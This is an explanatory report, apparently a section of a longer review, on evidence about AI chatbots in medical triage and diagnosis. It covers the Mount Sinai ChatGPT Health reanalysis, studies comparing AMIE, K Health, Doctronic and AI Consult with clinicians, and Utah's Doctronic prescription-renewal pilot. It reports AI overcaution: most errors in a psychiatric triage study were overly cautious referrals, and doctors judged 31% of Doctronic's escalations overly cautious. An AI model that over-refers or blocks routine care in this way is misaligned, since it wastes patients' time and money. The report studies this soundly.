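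Their first experiment used 17 scenarios of their own. Five models were right 63.6% of the time under the exam-style instructions and 70.1% when they answered ordinary patient messages freely. The formats differed most on an asthma case, which they ran 25 times in each. GPT-5.2 sent the patient to the emergency room 4 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper concluded from this experiment that natural conversation rescues triage performance.

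The second experiment led the researchers to withdraw that conclusion as a general claim. They took the reference versions of all 60 Mount Sinai vignettes and gave them to six models in four formats:

1. The original prompt, with a letter as the answer.
2. The original wording without the answer instructions, so that the model could reply freely.
3. The same facts in a patient's own style of writing, with a free reply.
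4. The patient-style message with a letter as the answer.

An LLM wrote the patient-style messages. A doctor checked them against the originals, and the researchers replaced eight whose content or urgency differed. Two other LLMs converted the free-text replies into letters.

| Format | Within the accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
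| Original wording, free reply | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient wording, free reply | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Plain patient wording therefore did not improve accuracy overall. Accuracy was slightly lower than with the original prompt when the reply was free, and slightly higher when the reply was a letter. The results in the emergency column vary much more, but they are based on the same four vignettes as the Mount Sinai figure and have the same weakness.

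### Scoring advice that depends on the patient

When the models replied freely, every under-triaged emergency was scored as level C, but the replies were usually more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The four-level scale has no level for same-day care, and the judging models were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they recorded C.

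By a keyword count, 60% of the free replies to patient-style messages made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. Doctors often do the same, but a test that ends after one message counts the first reply as the final advice.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also had a doctor review a sample of 23 replies, weighted towards difficult cases. The doctor rated 20 as safe and did not think the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency room. This is one person's opinion, but asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors in the original test.

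The safety of conditional advice depends on the patient's ability to follow it. A person without ketone strips has to notice the clause about being unable to check their ketones. Participants in the Oxford trial often passed over correct suggestions, so some real patients would probably miss that clause. Neither the Mount Sinai test nor the reanalysis included patients.

The format also cannot explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. On the original prompt, the six models sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency room in all 12 responses. ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16, and it failed on the reference version that the six models saw. This may be partly because the product ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model, according to the Mount Sinai log. However, ChatGPT Health was right on 80.0% of all 60 reference vignettes, almost the same as the six models, so its weakness seems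 to have been narrow but in a dangerous case.

### The replies from OpenAI and the researchers

Brianna Bower, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told Healthcare Brew that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. This is a fair objection to the vignettes that gave only symptoms, but a weaker one for the asthma attack with test results, because that message already contained the oxygen level, peak flow and carbon dioxide that a careful questioner would have asked for. OpenAI also said that few people had access at the time, and Gizmodo reported that there was a waiting list.

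During peer review, a reviewer suggested that the Mount Sinai team let the product answer freely instead of choosing a letter. The team kept the letters because they can be scored without interpretation, but acknowledged that a free reply might hedge more. They also argued that their vignettes were complete and well organised, so the product was unlikely to do better with the partial accounts that real patients give. In the reanalysis, messages rewritten in patients' wording produced about as many missed emergencies as the original prompt when the product still had to answer with a letter. This does not settle how it would handle partial accounts, because the rewritten messages kept every fact.

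### Later tests of other systems

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the models behind 15 chatbots on 112 invented psychiatric cases. In 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), the models recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of emergency care. Across all levels of urgency, the models made 786 errors, of which 97.1% were too cautious. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in a similar order and differed mainly in where they drew the line between levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies exaggerated the urgency of other cases more. A developer can therefore reduce missed emergencies by making a chatbot more cautious, but this also leads to more unnecessary visits. Two of the paper's authors work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant.

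Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a result for OpenEvidence, another medical AI system, which under-triaged the emergencies in the Mount Sinai vignettes in 12.5% of its responses. All of its errors were on messages that gave only symptoms. This is another reason to treat the 51.6% as a result about one product in January 2026 and not about chatbots in general.

In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, using hospital records from 10,030 emergency department cases. They compared two experimental triage tools on a five-level urgency scale. A prompted LLM rated 13.1% of cases too low, and a version with added triage rules rated 29.8% too low. Among patients at the most urgent level, the first tool rated 67.1% too low, nearly always by a single level, and the second rated 85.1% too low. The version with rules gave the same urgency level every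 time when the researchers repeated 40 cases, so a tool's consistency doesn't show that it is safer. These patients had already reached the hospital, so the test concerns who should be seen first, not whether to go.

### How well people triage

A chatbot's error rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, 24 doctors assessed 1,294 recorded calls to out-of-hours services in Denmark. They found clinically relevant under-triage in 7.3% of calls handled by GPs, 6.1% of those handled by doctors from other specialties, and 3.7% of those handled by nurses using decision-support software. The nurses sent more callers to unnecessarily urgent care than the GPs did. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the same trade-off between under-triage and over-triage among chatbots.

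These Danish rates cover all calls, while the 51.6% covers only emergencies, so they are not comparable. Across all the Mount Sinai vignettes with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 9.0% of responses, and across all 960 responses it did so in 4.8%. Those figures are close to the Danish ones, but they do not establish that the product is as safe as a telephone line, because the cases were invented and the product received the facts without having to ask for them.

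Telephone staff can do badly at asking questions. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, actors posing as patients phoned 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres with problems of low or moderate urgency. Staff asked 21% of the questions that the agreed standard required, reached the right outcome in 58% of calls, and underestimated the urgency in 41%. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in only 3.5% of responses at levels B and C. The Dutch study dates from 2008, and the comparison favours ChatGPT Health because the messages it received were complete. But the study shows that a human service can fall far short of good practice. According to the same paper, telephone staff respond very accurately to highly urgent cases, where ChatGPT Health had the most trouble.

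Doctors also disagree about the right answer. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 clinicians to rate their psychiatric cases, and two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level 63.1% of the time. The three Mount Sinai doctors agreed far more often, but they worked from guidelines that one of them had collected. Neither Ramaswamy's team nor Fraile Navarro's gave the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes behind the headline to telephone nurses or a panel of GPs, so there is no human error rate for those cases.

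A better test would follow real patients. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) compared the advice given in 98,946 calls to England's urgent care telephone service with callers' emergency department visits and hospital admissions over the next 24 hours. The chatbot studies have no such outcome data. In the English service, staff without clinical training take the first call, and about half of callers then speak to a clinician. ChatGPT Health can recommend speaking to a clinician, but the user has to arrange it.

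### When to rely on a chatbot's referral

The evidence supports relying on a chatbot more when it says to go to hospital than when it says to wait. Waiting on mistaken advice can be fatal, whereas an unnecessary trip wastes time and money, perhaps a lot of money in the United States. The errors in the Mount Sinai test came in illnesses that can worsen within hours. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor at Harvard Medical School who studies AI, discourages people from using it to triage emergencies, while Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, says the advice is "substantially better than nothing". They can both be right, because a person with no one to call may learn from a chatbot that a severe headache with fever and a stiff neck needs a hospital, while someone who can reach a nurse by telephone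 has little reason to accept its assurance that a worsening asthma attack can wait until tomorrow.

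## AI and doctors compared on the same patients

Neither the Oxford trial nor the Mount Sinai test gave its cases to practising doctors as well as to AI. Other studies have compared the two directly, and they provide the strongest evidence that AI can equal a clinician. Most of that evidence concerns four systems that companies built for medical use, not ordinary consumer chatbots:

- AMIE, an experimental LLM system from Google that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses.
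- K Health's software, which does a similar job at a virtual clinic run with Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles.
- Doctronic, an LLM system from a New York company that later took part in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals.
- AI Consult, which checks clinicians' decisions at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya.

The studies measure four things: how often AI and clinicians agree, how experts rate the work of each, how many errors clinicians avoid when AI helps them, and whether patients get better. Patients presumably care most about getting better, which is also the hardest of the four to measure.

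### Agreement between AI and clinicians

In *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (2025), Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues compared the AI system Doctronic with clinicians in 500 consecutive non-emergency telehealth visits in the US. Each patient first answered Doctronic's questions by text, for a median of 8.4 minutes, and Doctronic wrote a note with several possible diagnoses and a plan. A doctor or other licensed clinician then received the note and saw the same patient by video. OpenAI's GPT-4 compared Doctronic's notes with the clinicians' and rated the leading diagnosis as the same in 81% of visits and the treatment plans as compatible in 99.2%.

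Hayat and colleagues, who all own shares in Doctronic, acknowledge that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". The clinicians could read Doctronic's note before the visit, which may have drawn them towards its diagnosis, and nobody checked how the patients fared.

"Compatible" was also a loose standard. For a 41-year-old woman with a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache, Doctronic ranked a viral throat infection first and strep throat third, and recommended a strep test, with antibiotics if it was positive. On the video call, the clinician learned that the woman's daughter had been diagnosed with strep a few days earlier, and decided, partly for that reason, to treat the mother for strep. GPT-4 counted the two plans as compatible, although they differed on whether to treat before testing. Doctronic's note does not mention the daughter's illness.

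*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI and the doctor agreed in 56.8% of 461 visits to the Cedars-Sinai virtual clinic. The study used a stricter definition of agreement, under which the two had to match on the type of diagnosis, the drug and its dose, the laboratory tests and any referral. The difference in definitions probably explains more of the gap from Doctronic's 99.2% than the quality of the two systems does.

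Agreement also depends on how ill the patients are. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which the clinician's diagnosis was on the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Those clinicians, too, could see the list. *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure* compared four AI systems with doctors on the first treatment for this dangerous condition. It measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 when two parties agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For five treatments, including diuretics and breathing support, kappa ranged from 0.01 to 0.45.

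Finding out whether the AI or the doctor did better requires someone to judge the quality of their decisions, which an agreement score doesn't measure. The two can agree completely and both be wrong. In about 5% of the Cedars-Sinai visits, reviewers considered both the AI's recommendations and the doctor's decisions inadequate or potentially harmful. When the two disagree, the AI's agreement score falls even if the doctor was wrong.

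### Expert ratings of K Health and Doctronic

The Cedars-Sinai patients were adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms who used the clinic in June and July 2024. K Health's software, which is not an LLM, asked each patient about 25 questions and read their medical record. A doctor then saw the patient by video. The doctors could scroll down to the AI's recommendations, but nobody knows how often they did.

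Four experienced doctors reviewed the cases and rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating doctors' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions potentially harmful, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped conduct the reviews.

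Reviewers found that the AI followed guidelines more closely, while doctors more often prescribed antibiotics for viral infections or treated repeated urinary infections without ordering a urine culture. Doctors did better when patients changed their story between the questionnaire and the call, or when the diagnosis depended on seeing the patient. Doctors also avoided some unnecessary emergency department referrals that the AI made, such as for young, healthy people with COVID-19.

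K Health's software withholds its other recommendations when the chance that a patient needs the emergency department is neither clearly low nor clearly high, which is sensible in a clinic where every patient goes on to see a doctor. It withheld them in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records. The comparison excludes those visits, so the AI's higher ratings do not cover the triage decisions that were hardest for it.

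Doctronic's study included a similar but smaller review. One doctor read the 97 pairs of notes in which GPT-4 had found different leading diagnoses. The doctor preferred Doctronic's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine. In 36 cases the diagnoses were the same but worded differently, and in 17 the doctor could not decide. Doctronic's notes had a recognisable style, so this reviewer also knew which notes were Doctronic's.

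### AMIE with actors and with patients

Google's researchers have done more to hide from evaluators whether advice came from an AI or a doctor. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. In each scenario, a trained actor played the patient twice by text chat, once with Google's AI system, AMIE, and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which was which. Specialist doctors then rated the consultations and preferred AMIE on 30 of 32 criteria. They found no significant difference on the other two, one of which was whether the consultation gave appropriate advice on seeking more urgent care. The actors preferred AMIE on 25 of 26 criteria.

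Tu and colleagues also examined why AMIE's diagnoses were better by having it diagnose from transcripts of the doctors' consultations. It did about as well as it had from its own conversations, and better than the doctors. The doctors had therefore collected enough information but drawn less accurate conclusions from it. However, doctors do not normally consult by typing, so the format may have made them look worse than they are in practice.

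Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, compared an AI called AMIE with clinicians at a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A hundred adults had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched each conversation on a shared screen and could stop it. The clinicians who later saw the patients could examine them and read their medical records, which AMIE could not do. They also received the transcript of the conversation and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

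Eight weeks later, three doctors used the medical records to establish a final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 90% of cases, ranked it in the top three in 75% and ranked it first in 56%. The study gives no equivalent figures for the clinicians. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on the judgement of clinicians, some of whom had read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy in those cases therefore partly measures how far clinicians agreed with it. Its accuracy was also high in the other 46 cases, though apparently a little lower.

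A panel of doctors then rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans against the clinicians'. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. To disguise the source, the researchers cut each pair of diagnosis lists to the same length and put the plans into a standard format, but this worked only partly. Raters guessed the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right (59% of all cases).

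The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, but they commented on three, in one case to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care. This is a good safety record, but the patients were a selected group. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a computer. The study therefore could not test AMIE on the kind of case in which ChatGPT Health performed worst.

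Real patients were also less satisfied with AMIE than actors were. Fewer than half of those in Boston felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Results with actors may therefore overstate how much people would trust such a system with their own health.

### Examination, tests and follow-up

A typed consultation leaves out whatever a doctor learns by looking at the patient, listening to the chest or pressing on the abdomen. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this explains why AMIE's plans were less practical. A doctor who can rule out a disease by examination does not need to order a test for it. One of Doctronic's cases shows a similar difference. Doctronic proposed blood tests, a barium X-ray, an endoscopy and a CT scan for a man with long-standing reflux whose food was sticking in his throat. The clinician asked for the endoscopy and told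 him to take his reflux medicine daily and see his own doctor within two days.

AI has begun to conduct examinations by video. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports 120 simulated consultations in which doctors equalled or beat a system called AI co-clinician in every area. They scored 84% to the AI's 73% for their lists of possible diagnoses, and 90% to its 82% for their management plans. The largest gaps were in empathy, checking that patients had understood, and asking about past illnesses.

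Three months later, a Google team reported a better result for AMIE in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They compared it with ten US primary care doctors on 100 scenarios played by actors. AMIE could see and hear the actors and guide them through physical tests, such as holding out both arms to check for weakness. Other doctors rated AMIE as good as or better than the ten doctors at history-taking, diagnosis, management and examination. The actors preferred AMIE's explanations but felt a better rapport with the doctors, even though the doctors kept their cameras off to match AMIE, which had no visible face.

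The two studies used different systems, doctors and scenarios, so the difference between their results does not measure progress precisely. The AMIE study could include only signs that an actor can perform, such as a tremor or a wince when pressing on a sore spot, but not an enlarged liver. Its scenarios also left out children, skin problems and intimate examinations. Nagda and colleagues report that AMIE still had difficulty with precise anatomical locations and very fast movements.

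Follow-up care is harder to simulate than a single consultation. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, actors took part in three text consultations, usually about two days apart, with new information at each visit. According to Google, specialists rated AMIE's overall management as equal to that of 21 primary care doctors, and its plans as more precise and closer to guidelines. This shows that AMIE can revise a plan when the facts change, but not that the plan would have worked, because the actors were not actually treated.

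### Clinicians' errors with and without AI

These comparisons also show how often clinicians make mistakes. The best-known figures from ordinary practice come from Penda Health. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal after each main step. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal before continuing but makes the final decision.

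*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors judged the quality of care from the clinical notes and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Staff of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study, and the tool uses OpenAI's model.

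In the study, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits, or 5.5 per 100. If those were 16% of the total, clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in about 35 of every 100 visits. The same calculation for treatment errors (one prevented for every 13.9 visits, a 13% reduction) gives about 55 per 100.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors working alone included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 65% of consultations, compared with 75% for doctors with an AI assistant.

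| Study | What counted as an error | Clinicians alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeltzer and colleagues | Decision inadequate or potentially harmful | 21%* | 14% (AI alone) |
| *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot* | Correct diagnosis not in top three | 35% | 25% |
| Korom and colleagues | Diagnostic error | about 35% | about 29% |
| Korom and colleagues | Treatment error | about 55% | about 48% |

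*These doctors had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them.

The clinicians' rates, with or without AI, are all higher than the usual estimate of 10–15% for diagnostic errors, but they measure different things. A reviewer reading notes may count a poorly recorded decision as a bad one, and a simulated case is often harder than a typical appointment. The Kenyan figures are also for clinical officers, not doctors. Still, assuming that clinicians are nearly always right would be a mistake.

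The benefit of AI assistance is less consistent than the table suggests. The systematic review of teleconsultation also covers a randomised trial of 50 healthcare providers, mostly doctors, in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. When GPT-4.1 rather than doctors rated the Penda visits, the measured reductions in errors were larger, at 19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment. This is a reason for caution about the Doctronic study, which relied on an LLM for its main results.

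### Better decisions and patients' health

A randomised trial at Penda has since tested whether fewer errors lead to better health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was whether treatment failed within 14 days, as judged by experts.

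Blinded reviewers examined the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they considered the clinician's diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI Consult, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

The small difference in those raw percentages should not count against the tool, because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the busiest clinic, for example, clinicians with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but plausible values ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial therefore found no significant effect on health, but it did not rule out a useful one.

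Better decisions might not produce a measurable improvement, partly because most people in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. If clinicians made treatment errors in about 55% of visits, as the earlier study implies, and treatment failed in only 2%, fewer than one error in 25 could have led to a failure within two weeks. Some errors, such as a missed case of high blood pressure, may do harm later, but a 14-day trial would not detect it. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

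The other reason is that clinicians often did not act on the advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 cases with red alerts and considered the AI's advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases, and in most of these the clinician must have failed to act fully on sound advice. The Oxford participants similarly left correct suggestions out of their answers, but the clinicians were trained staff who had to acknowledge the alert.

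The reviewers also considered 42 of the 1,000 alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A clinician can reject such advice, but a patient using a chatbot alone may not recognise it. So a trial of clinicians using AI cannot show what would happen if the AI replaced them, even if it had found a clear health benefit.

AI Consult did appear to save money. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the system cost about four cents per patient, although its total running cost would be higher. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now well behind the leading models. A newer model might give better advice, but that would not necessarily lead more clinicians to follow it.

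### The tasks AI has matched

The evidence that AI matches doctors is strongest for turning a patient's account into a list of likely diagnoses. AMIE was better at this than primary care doctors in blinded tests with actors playing patients. It was about as good as clinicians when tested with real patients in Boston, although the clinicians had more information. AI has probably also matched doctors at interviewing a cooperative adult with one non-emergency problem. For common infections, K Health's recommendations followed guidelines at least as well as the doctors' decisions.

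AMIE's treatment plans were as safe and appropriate as the clinicians' but less practical and more expensive, which is closer to a partial match. The case for AI examination by video rests mainly on one study by the system's developer, with ten doctors and no real patients. None of these studies shows that AI matches a doctor at examining patients by touch, treating severe illness or managing a disease over months. The Boston study, which is the best test with real patients, included no emergencies.

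Most of these studies compared AI with ordinary primary care clinicians, often working remotely, rather than specialists with access to a hospital. That is a fair comparison for many of the questions people take to a chatbot. But a consumer chatbot may not interview its users as AMIE does, and in the Fitbit study, a chatbot's suggestions were less accurate when the user led the conversation.

Nearly every real patient in these studies also saw a clinician, who could correct the AI's advice or add what it had missed, so the results cannot show how patients would fare with the AI alone. Basu (2026) notes that evidence from live clinical care is still scarce and existing trials are narrow. Google has launched a nationwide study of AI in real-world virtual care.

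## Utah's AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Doctronic, an AI system, renews prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. In later phases, the system is meant to complete renewals without a clinician's approval. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the pilot the first state-approved programme in the US to give an AI system a legal role in such decisions.

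Renewal is a favourable case for AI because someone else has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and much of the remaining work is asking standard questions. But doctors in Utah disagree with the state about how much judgement renewals still require.

### How a renewal works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) permits Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, from vitamin D and antihistamines to antidepressants, contraceptives, steroids and blood thinners. None are controlled substances. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title calls it a draft. Doctronic may supply 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug but may not start a new one or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

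A patient first proves their identity through an outside verification company, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic matches the name and reads the drug and dose from the picture. It then checks Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions, for anything more recent. If the database shows a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a Utah-licensed provider.

Doctronic then interviews the patient, asking what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has new side effects, allergies or symptoms. It also asks about other medicines, recent changes in health and any laboratory tests the drug requires. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends the renewal to the patient's pharmacy. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it must pass the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can pharmacists, who see that the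 renewal came from an AI.

Medical Economics reported a $4 fee and a free video visit for patients who need one. Doctronic's ordinary video visits cost $39 when the company applied to join the programme.

Press accounts describe the review phases in different ways. The signed agreement sets out three:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
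3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state has since made the first phase longer. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval. This is an improvement, because a good record with antihistamines is no evidence about blood thinners, and 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would have averaged little more than one per drug.

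### The rules Utah set aside

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, in which a company can test a product under supervision while the state does not enforce rules that would otherwise block it. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic's AI when it authorises renewals. The division also relaxed some duties of telehealth providers, including creating a medical record and making it available to the patient.

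A third concession protects the doctors whose names appear on the prescriptions. The division will not discipline a doctor for relying on the AI if the doctor only lends their name to the renewal and has no direct contact with the patient, though the patient can still sue. This does not match the Office's FAQ, which describes the named doctor as an "accountable practitioner" and the licensing standards for such doctors as unchanged.

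Utah could not waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) whether such systems are medical devices that need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe. Doctronic's executives would not tell a reporter whether they had sought FDA permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

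### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months, all from the phase in which doctors check every case. Doctronic recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed these cases and usually agreed with the AI, so 97% of its recommendations were approved by at least one doctor. Doctronic escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

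Those percentages imply the following outcomes for every 100 requests:

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| Escalate | Doctor agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Doctor thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. Second doctors approved about two-thirds of the disputed renewals. If they had reviewed every renewal and been exactly as strict as the first doctors, they would also have objected to some that the first doctors had passed, and both doctors would have approved only about 85% of the AI's recommendations. On the same assumption, two doctors would agree with each other about 88%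 of the time, slightly less often than one doctor agreed with the AI. This fits the state's summary, in its *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They had a reason to want the pilot to succeed, though they queried one recommendation in eleven. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. If there had been 250 requests, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and the true rate behind the 97% could plausibly be anywhere from 94% to 99%. Even if none of those 180 renewals caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as one in 60.

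*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, which the Office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. But a doctor had approved every renewal in that period, so the safety record reflects the AI's work combined with a doctor's review.

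A larger weakness is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If Doctronic failed to ask about a new medicine, or the patient forgot to mention one, the reviewing doctor would probably not have known. The results test how well Doctronic judged the facts it had, but are much weaker evidence of how well it gets the facts from patients.

### The medical board's objection

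On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. Their letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026) makes two complaints. One is that the board learned of the agreement only after the service was live. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press that the message to members had been "no, you don't have a say in it".

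The other complaint is about the purpose of a renewal, which the board regards as an occasion to reassess the patient, adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that review, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, adds that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check on their other health problems. Even if an AI handled every renewal correctly, it could remove the reason for that visit.

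The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that Doctronic's interview covers side effects, interactions and effectiveness, and that patients must still see a doctor at regular intervals. Their main reason for refusing was that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill.

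That was a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it did not address the board's concern, which was renewal without a doctor. The interview addresses it better because it covers most of the board's list, though it cannot cover everything. A pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics (2026) observed that Doctronic cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. The doctor who first prescribed the drug also receives no alert. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that patients are responsible for telling their doctors, though the renewal appears in the Surescripts database.

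### What doctors do when they renew

The board's letter describes careful practice, but not necessarily how doctors usually renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed usual practice on May 6 in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), where it considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full health record before renewing a drug.

It concedes that the patient's health record would help. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected. A health record may also show that the patient's kidneys are failing, that a specialist stopped the drug last month, or that a patient on an antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

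But many human renewals happen without that information. In primary care, refill requests often go into a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with little review of each patient's recent tests. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. Utah already lets a pharmacist give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without a prescriber's approval. On this argument, requiring Doctronic to have full records would hold the AI to a standard that several human services do not meet.

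The memorandum acknowledges limits to this comparison. Emergency doctors also lack records, but they can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know the customer. Doctronic serves patients with long-term illness, for whom past records matter most. An emergency refill is a stopgap, while Doctronic's renewals are meant to be routine. The memorandum also acknowledges that precise national data are limited on the central point, how closely doctors look at each request. So the board described the human service at its best and the state described it as it often seems to be, but neither has measured it.

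Under a compromise the Office recommended, Doctronic must encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and must record the reason if they decline both. A strict requirement would have shut out many of the people the pilot is supposed to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Their realistic alternative to Doctronic may be running out of medicine.

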